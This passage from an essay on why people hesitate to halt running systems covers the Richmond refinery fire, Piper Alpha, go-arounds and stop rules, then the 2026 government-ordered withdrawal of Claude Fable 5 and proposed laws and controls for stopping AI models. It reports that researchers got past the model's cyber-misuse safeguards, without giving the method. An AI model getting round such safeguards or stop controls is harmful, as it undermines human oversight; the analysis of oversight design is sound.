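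The measurements were misleading because inspectors had mostly taken them on fittings that were high in silicon. Sulphur in hot oil can corrode steel with very little silicon up to 16 times as fast as steel with more. The leaking section, 52 inches long, contained almost no silicon, and Chevron had no measuring point on it.

The group decided to strip off the insulation and look at the pipe before choosing between a clamp and a shutdown. Firefighters first pulled at the insulation with a pike pole, a long pole with a hooked metal end, and stopped when the pipe moved. The pole may have pierced the pipe. Contractors then built a scaffold so that two firefighters could cut the insulation away by hand. White vapour came out, but they carried on. Then the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Colleagues put out the fire and, on instructions from operations staff, used hoses to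 blast off more insulation. Oil began to spray from the pipe.

Several managers decided only then to shut the unit down, which takes hours. A cloud of vapour soon engulfed 19 people. Eighteen got out before it ignited at 6:33 p.m., and the other, a firefighter in a fire engine, escaped through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

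Like Knight's engineers, the group investigated a fault in a running system and probably made it worse. They could have shut the unit down before removing the insulation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that there had been enough time for an emergency shutdown, or at least to remove the liquid from the pipe.

### Why nobody used the authority to stop

Employees used Chevron's policy, called Stop Work Authority, when a colleague skipped a step or wore the wrong protective equipment. Shutting down a process unit was a much bigger decision. One employee told investigators he had recommended a shutdown and then walked away because he "let the head operator handle the decisions". Another asked whether they should stop and reconsider the job, and was told it was an emergency. He gave up arguing because he didn't "want to take any flack for stopping the job" himself.

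The second man's worry was reasonable. If he had forced a shutdown and the pipe had turned out to need only a clamp, everyone would have known who had caused the outage. Nobody had to take personal responsibility for keeping the unit running. About 40 people came to the leak that afternoon, and in the Board's account, a group decided at each stage to try one more thing.

Staff surveys suggest this fear was growing. In 2008, 95% of the refinery's operators and mechanics said they would like to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they would do it. The share who thought stopping work could get people into trouble rose from 7% in 2008 to 12% in 2010. Over the same period, the share of managers and engineers willing to stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%. The Board calls both changes statistically significant, but the second is weak evidence because only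 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008. By an ordinary comparison of two samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

Fear was only part of the explanation. Some of the firefighters thought the oil was about 130°F, and nobody at the scene knew how badly the pipe had thinned. Experience may also have reassured them. In April 2010 the refinery had kept another unit running for two days with a leaking jet-fuel pipe, despite operators' objections, and shut it down only when the leak got much worse.

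Shutdowns also carry risks. Perez points out that abruptly halting a process plant can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. This is a good reason to let experts decide how to do it, but it is also a reason to start early, because a shutdown that takes hours is of little use once oil is spraying from a pipe.

Asking first had contributed to a far worse disaster in 1988, when an explosion and fire on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha killed 167 men. The crews of two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which shared an oil pipeline with Piper, kept pumping after they learned of the fire. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the managers of both platforms were reluctant to take responsibility for shutting down production. Claymore's manager kept pumping while he tried to consult the company's onshore office, although his staff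 urged him to stop. Piper's manager had no control over the other platforms, as BTW Media notes. The pumping helped feed the fire, but stopping it might not have saved the platform. The gas line from Tartan burst only about twenty minutes after the first explosion, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large contents of three high-pressure pipelines.

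### California's refinery rule

California rewrote its refinery safety rules after the Richmond fire, with effect from October 2017. The rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires employers to guarantee three powers:

- Any employee or contractor may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee or contractor may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit.
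- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

The rule gives most employees less than Chevron's policy already promised them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had wanted workers to be able to stop work they thought unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in. But the rule does name the operator, so an employee who recommends a shutdown knows whom to tell, and the operator has a legal basis for ordering one without first persuading a group of managers.

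Employers must also document each recommendation and each shutdown, including recommendations the operator rejects. This makes it easier to establish afterwards who let the unit run. The rule does not require the operator to record a reason for continuing. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 966, a bill from the 2025–26 session, contains the same three powers and would give employers until 1 April 2027 to implement them.

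Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed something similar for AI in October 2026. He argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person must always be able to stop one mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. This would be an improvement for many organisations, since most respondents to ISACA's poll didn't know how quickly theirs could halt an AI system. But everyone at the Richmond leak had that authority, so a company also has to decide what evidence is enough to act on, and what happens to someone who acts and turns out to be wrong.

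### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have clear authority to abandon a landing, and written rules about when they must. If an aircraft is too fast, off its flight path or not set up for landing by a certain height, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

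To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots in a study described in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017). If pilots had recently made both a go-around and an unstable landing, the researchers randomly assigned them to recall the last time they did one or the other. This makes it less likely that differences between the two groups' answers reflect a difference between cautious and bold pilots.

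| What pilots reported | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was risky or unmanageable (scale to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| We should not have made the decision we did (scale to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession to land (scale to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Pressure from the company to land (scale to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| My company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
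| My company reprimands pilots for unstable landings | 50% | 45% |

Most of the pilots who landed hadn't thought they were in danger. Few in either group feared punishment for going around, and the threat of punishment for landing seems to have made little difference. Many also thought their company's criteria were unrealistic. Conversation in the cockpit may have mattered more. Across the whole survey, 56% of those describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing an unstable landing.

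Memory may exaggerate the gap in perceived risk. A pilot who landed safely has a reason to remember the approach as manageable, and one who went around has a reason to remember it as dangerous. Still, the pilots who landed tended to agree that they had made the wrong decision, so they weren't simply defending their decision.

The 3% figure also makes pilots look more reckless than they probably are. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and 12 of those end in a go-around. Full compliance would add 388 go-arounds. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, so full compliance would add about 39 such outcomes. Blajev and Curtis accept that a go-around makes sense only when it is safer than landing, and they think the existing guidelines may require some go-arounds on approaches with very little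 risk. They also estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, but this rough estimate assumes that the extra go-arounds would end safely.

### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron demonstrated it in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that a certain salad dressing will do it. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. His intention and the result are the same in both cases, but most people judged recommending the dressing to be worse.

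The finding has held up fairly well in studies of moral judgement. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (2020) and found a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) found a similar average across 49 results, though with a wide margin of error and some signs that journals had favoured positive findings.

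The evidence about what people choose to do is weaker. Ilana Ritov and Baron reported in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) that many people would refuse a vaccine that could kill a child, even when the disease was more likely to kill the child. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb asked about similar choices in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003), using questions they considered fairer, and found little sign of a general bias against vaccinating.

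People at Richmond responded to the leak by building a scaffold, cutting away metal and spraying the pipe with hoses. They seem to have preferred small steps that kept the unit running to one large step that would stop it. Omission bias would help to explain why a late stop attracts less blame than a needless one, but it explains the response at Richmond poorly because the people there took so many actions.

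People also judge an omission more harshly when it was the person's job to prevent the harm, as Jonathan Haidt and Baron found in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgement of Acts and Omissions* (1996). Naming someone responsible for stopping a system should therefore increase the blame that person faces for stopping it late. If no one is named, each bystander may wait for the others. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), smoke began to fill a room where people were completing a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, compared with one in ten of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. But Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

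### Continuing with the plan

Aviation researchers use the term plan continuation error for sticking to a plan despite signs that it should change. Judith Orasanu and colleagues (2001) re-examined 51 poor tactical decisions that US investigators had identified in a study of 37 airline accidents, and found that 38 of the decisions were errors of this kind. All the cases ended in an accident, so they can't show how often continuing works out well.

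One explanation is escalation of commitment, which probably played some part in Robodebt. Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare (2002) tested this directly in a flight simulator, where pilots met worsening weather either early or late in a flight. The pilots who met it early flew further into it before turning back and were more optimistic about conditions. If past investment were the main cause, the pilots who met it late should have flown further. The early group seem to have misread the weather, perhaps because they had had less time to see it change.

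That fits the airline survey, in which the pilots who landed saw little risk. It also fits Richmond, where the group had decided that the pipe was basically sound and could still see each new sign of trouble as something to deal with during the repair. If people continue because they misread the danger, telling them to be braver won't help much. They need better information, or a limit set before the trouble began.

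### Whether people speak up

Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety in 1999 as a shared belief that a team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting a mistake or challenging a colleague. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors. Most later evidence is also correlational, so it is hard to tell whether feeling safe makes people speak up or whether being heard makes them feel safe.

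Training people to speak up has had disappointing results. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists, some of whom attended a workshop on challenging colleagues. In a simulated operation afterwards, those who had attended were no more likely to challenge a colleague than those who had not.

Whether staff challenge an order may depend as much on what they know as on their courage. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and 16 out of 18 refused to give the overdose. The firefighters at Richmond also lacked information. They thought the oil was at 130°F, and the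 U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes that some of them would have raised concerns if they had known the real temperature.

How people are treated after speaking up also affects whether others will. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information, and said it had not dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The three disputed this, accused the company of putting its interests before safety, and said they feared that its communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

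### Making a stop ordinary

Toyota addressed this hesitation by making it less disruptive to call for a stop. A worker on its assembly line who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, and stops there only if the two of them haven't solved the problem. Most pulls therefore take only a minute of somebody's attention. Pulling the cord is also a normal part of the job, so a worker has no reason to be ashamed of an unnecessary pull.

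The best evidence comes from a plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors closed in 1982. Toyota reopened it with GM two years later, using the cord and many of the same workers. James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos reported in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that the plant had 45 defects per 100 cars in 1987, the same as a Toyota plant in Japan, compared with 130 at a GM plant in Massachusetts. This shows American workers could use the system well, but not how much the cord contributed, because Toyota also changed training, management and the way teams worked. The method is also hard to copy in a refinery, where a shutdown takes hours and there is no less disruptive way to stop.

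Software companies use error budgets to decide in advance how much failure is too much. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may fail for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) gives a sample policy under which a team that uses up its error budget over four weeks must halt all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes. Because the rule is set beforehand, the team doesn't have to argue about it during a crisis, and nobody has to take the blame for calling the halt. But the policy stops only new releases and leaves the faulty service running. The evidence for it is mostly companies' descriptions of their own practice, not comparisons with teams that work differently.

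In a blameless review, staff explain after an incident what they knew and why they acted as they did, without fear of punishment. In 2001, Denmark tried a version of this by giving air traffic controllers confidentiality and legal protection for reporting their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. That is strong evidence that fear had kept people quiet, though more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines follow up every unstable landing in this way and set targets for how often crews comply. A couple of airlines told them that their crews go around almost every time the rules require it, so the 3% rate isn't inevitable.

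### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Chevron's main remedy was a new procedure for leaks. Staff now clear the area, meet at a safe distance and work through a checklist that covers the temperature of the oil, its ignition point and the pipe's corrosion history. Some answers require a shutdown. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says a leak like the one in 2012 would now meet the criteria for a shutdown. The board prefers the checklist to relying on Stop Work Authority, because staff only have to decide whether the leak meets the criteria, and the person who orders the shutdown can point to the procedure.

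Blajev and Curtis think automatic cockpit warnings could be the most effective way to get pilots to go around. The idea fits their evidence, since a warning corrects a pilot who has misjudged the risk, but they did not test one in their study.

Automatic triggers can also do damage. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if share prices fell by 7%. The rule closed them twice in its first four days of trading, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended it. People may change their behaviour when they can see a trigger coming, so this is less of a problem when the trigger responds to the condition of a pipe than when it responds to what traders do.

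People who hear frequent false alarms gradually come to expect a harmless explanation. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the pipework. Operators blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid, but the real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Perez uses the case to show that a stop depends on somebody recognising the signal.

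The harm from a needless stop is sometimes small and measurable. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

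## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the cost of going offline

Greater Anglia could measure its needless stops in minutes of delay, but the losses from withdrawing a leading AI model are much harder to know because companies seldom withdraw one that customers want. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone, and it stayed offline for 19 days. The episode gives unusually direct evidence of what customers lose when a model suddenly becomes unavailable, but weaker evidence of what a company would lose by withdrawing one voluntarily.

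### Three days on sale

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and used smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that looked dangerous, such as those for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

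On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, says instead that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models itself within 24 hours, and that it refused.

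The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June the government let a limited set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, with the big cloud providers to follow.

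### The evidence for the order

The order did not specify the danger. Nolan (2026) lists three reported reasons: Amazon's warning, worries about unauthorised Chinese access, and fears about cybersecurity. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government in the same way because they were less capable than Mythos. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed more widely, anyone could have used a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human experts. The government could not have undone attacks already carried out, which is a reasonable argument for acting before all the facts are known.

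Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It argued that the reported technique was narrow, had revealed only minor, known flaws, and had led to no harm. It wrote that new releases would essentially stop if every company had to withdraw a model for a finding like this. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

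Anthropic's later tests support its case, as several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the withdrawal did almost nothing to reduce the danger that Amazon had demonstrated, because Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout. But the tests covered only Amazon's technique and could not rule out that someone would find a more powerful one.

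The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, took a position between the two. He thought the evidence was very weak, but that the government needs the power to demand a withdrawal in an emergency and that Anthropic should have complied when asked. These views are compatible. Anthropic had done some checks by Friday evening, and pausing for a few days to finish them with the government might have been much less disruptive than 19 days offline. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a voluntary pause or a move to fix the problem would have prevented the order, though such a claim is easy to make in hindsight.

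### Which costs appeared

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues predicted why a developer would avoid withdrawing a model. Its customers' products would break and its reputation would suffer. It would lose revenue during the outage, and more if customers moved elsewhere. Customers might have a legal claim if their contracts did not allow for a withdrawal. Less cautious rivals would keep selling. The June 2026 withdrawal provides some evidence on each prediction, but few figures.

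When Fable 5 went offline, developers found automated work frozen partway through a task, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fable 5 had been out for only three days, no longer than Galactica, but few products had come to depend on Galactica. Developers may now build on new models faster than they did then. Users had less time to become attached to Fable 5 than they had with GPT-4o.

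Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. But a substitute cannot take over a job already under way unless the customer has built a way to switch, and it may be much worse at the task. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand.

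Nobody has published a reliable figure for lost revenue. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that two readings of Anthropic's revenue about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the effect of the suspension. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, reported that customers who had upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June received partial refunds.

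Fortune (2026) also suggested that the order might make investors less keen on Anthropic, which a recent funding round had valued at $965 billion and which had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The forecasting firm FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected the delay to come mainly from having to explain the order to regulators. These estimates are forecasts and do not measure an actual loss.

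The Pentagon announced on 15 June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). It had been moving them since it fell out with Anthropic months earlier over military uses of Claude, so the withdrawal did not cause the shift.

No customer lawsuits appear in these accounts. Tech Jack Solutions warned business customers that standard service agreements usually don't cover a government-ordered suspension, so the customers would bear the loss. The prediction about rivals was only partly right. Rivals kept selling their existing models, but the government also held back OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, which began with a limited preview on 26 June.

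### What a forced withdrawal can reveal

A forced withdrawal shows how quickly a company can switch off a model, how many of its customers can cope without it, and how long it takes to restore it, but not whether the company would have been willing to switch it off without being forced. Several of the costs would also have been different if Anthropic had acted on its own.

| | Forced withdrawal | Voluntary withdrawal |
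|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The company can point to the order | The company has to admit a possible fault, though customers may respect its caution |
| Contracts | A legal order may excuse the outage | The contract must give the company the right to withdraw |
| Rivals | The government may restrict them too | They can go on selling |
| Warning to customers | Almost none | The company can give notice unless the danger is immediate |
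| Return | The government decides when | The company usually decides when |

The first three rows suggest that a voluntary withdrawal would cost the company more than the June 2026 withdrawal did, and the last two suggest that it would cost less. The June losses are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of a voluntary withdrawal.

The hours before the order are more informative, because Anthropic could still have chosen to withdraw the model and refused. Fear of the costs that O'Brien and colleagues describe may have influenced the decision, as may a sincere belief that the evidence was poor, but the public record doesn't show how much either mattered.

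Anthropic had been more willing to stop work that no customers depended on. It rolled back the training of Mythos Preview in February and, as Perez notes, froze some of its training environments in April. It did not disclose either step until August.

### Who may order a stop

No American law gave the government a specific power to stop an AI model. The government used export controls, which normally govern sales and access abroad. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government testing of powerful new models but expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

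The duties in the EU's AI Act take effect in stages. Under Article 14(4)(e), providers must build high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or education, so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. This matters for an AI agent, which may have sent half of a set of payments when someone presses the button.

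Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Perez objects that the people who must decide whether to stop are the ones who want to keep the system running, and that they rely on instructions written by the company that sold it.

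No public authority can press the Article 14 stop button itself, but national authorities can require companies to withdraw or recall a dangerous high-risk system. The European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model such as Fable 5, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In Perez's survey, seven of forty instruments have a binding stopping requirement. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make it seven of 28. But some of the seven are weaker than they sound. California's, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can't label its output as AI-made.

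Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a running system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnamese agencies can require a suspension after a serious incident. None of the forty instruments specifies who may approve a restart or on what evidence.

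The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular kind of use and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could directly order these developers to take proportionate action. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

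When Perez published his article on 4 October, the bill had one cosponsor and was with a subcommittee. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it had been law in June, it might not have authorised that month's order, because it applies after an incident has happened, whereas the government acted on a warning. It also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

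### Needless and political stops

The June order illustrates why people worry about making AI systems easy to stop. A company tends to stop too late because it pays for the outage, while other people may suffer the harm. An official has the opposite incentive, because the public will blame the official for a cyberattack, while the company and its customers pay for a needless outage. Making it easy for officials to stop AI systems could therefore replace a bias towards stopping too late with a bias towards stopping too soon.

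Politics may also have influenced the decision. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported complaints from administration officials that Anthropic had failed to honour the recent executive order on cybersecurity, and described the dispute as partly a clash of personalities. After the withdrawal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that events were proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out of his department. This doesn't show that the security concern was a pretext, since Amazon and other companies had raised it. But some companies that report a fault may compete with the developer, which is another reason to test a report before acting on it.

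A developer that fears arbitrary orders might withdraw a sound model to please officials, or hesitate to tell them about a fault. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing system, because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the eventual settlement a "fragile truce".

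The government stopped Fable 5 without a dedicated stopping law, so not having one offers little protection against political stops. A well-designed law could make them harder. Perez proposes that officials issuing an emergency order should give their reasons, identify the activity to stop, and spare other users as far as possible. The order should expire after a short period unless officials show again that they need it, and the company should get a prompt review. These rules would slow the government slightly in an emergency, but they would have obliged it to explain the June order.

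They would not deal with false orders. If a system halts for anyone who plausibly claims authority, a criminal or a rival could shut it down to cause harm. Perez therefore wants the controls to check who sent a command and whether that person has the right to send it, and to work independently of the AI they are meant to stop.

### Making a withdrawal cheaper

A good fallback lowers the evidence needed to justify a stop. The threshold from the Knight example, the cost of halting divided by the harm from waiting, can take this into account. Suppose that a fallback preserves a share *s* of the value customers get from the main model, and that switching to it costs *F*. Halting then makes sense when

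*p* > ((1 − *s*) × *D* + *F*) / (*h* × *w*)

Suppose an outage would cost $20 million and waiting would do $40 million of harm if the fault is real. Without a fallback, shutting the system down is worthwhile only if the probability of a real fault is above 50%. A fallback that preserves 90% of the system's value and costs $1 million to switch on lowers that threshold to 7.5%.

This works only if the fallback doesn't have the same fault. If it would do half as much of the same harm, the threshold doubles to 15%. If Opus 4.8 was as exposed to Amazon's technique as Anthropic's tests suggest, replacing Fable 5 with it could not have reduced that danger. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that a company may sometimes have to withdraw earlier versions too. Customers whose services affect safety may need to fall back on ordinary software or human staff. Perez would require hospitals, banks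 and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments, while their AI is interrupted.

A company can also prepare so that withdrawing a model cuts off fewer people. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an allowlist, a list of approved users who keep their access when everyone else loses it. Anthropic already had something like this in its trusted partners for Mythos 5, but it had no way to sort the public by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality. Such checks would allow a narrower restriction next time, but users would lose some privacy.

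Contracts can remove some of the financial pressure. O'Brien and colleagues want them to state that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model, what refunds or credits it will then owe, and which emergencies suspend its promises about availability. Without an exception for emergencies, a developer could face penalties for every extra hour it spends checking a dangerous model. But a contract only decides who bears the loss, and a clinic that agreed to the risk is still left without working software. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a shared fund, like those shipowners use to insure one another, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules to stop careless companies from relying on careful ones.

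Written scenarios and rehearsals help people act when their managers are unavailable. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins hijacking other users' requests between one and two in the morning, and about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers. An automatic limit restricts the model to essential users once 3% of responses get complaints. By five o'clock, staff have concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking.

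A rehearsal might expose a flaw in that plan. In the scenario, people see only about one in ten of the bad answers, because the rest go to automated programs. Even if all those people complained, their complaints would at first equal only 1.5% of all responses. If the company calculated its 3% limit as a share of all responses, the automatic restriction would not start until the fault had spread to 30% of requests. The plan also needs to extend to customers, because they can find out whether their own fallbacks work only if they switch to them before an emergency.

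### Conditions for restarting

Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions for Fable 5's return while it was offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. According to Axios, other agencies had approved the return by late June, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. The new classifier blocked more harmless requests in routine coding, so the episode still affected customers after the model came back.

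If the conditions for restarting were agreed in advance, a stop would be less daunting, because a company could estimate how long it would last. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill, the company and its independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended resuming the trial, keeping it paused or restarting it slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed its advice. This process gave outsiders a say but could be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

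An agreed measure of severity would help in deciding both when to withdraw a model and when to restore it. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. Anthropic promises to start putting protections in place for the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its published outline does not include a score at which it would withdraw a model or restore one.
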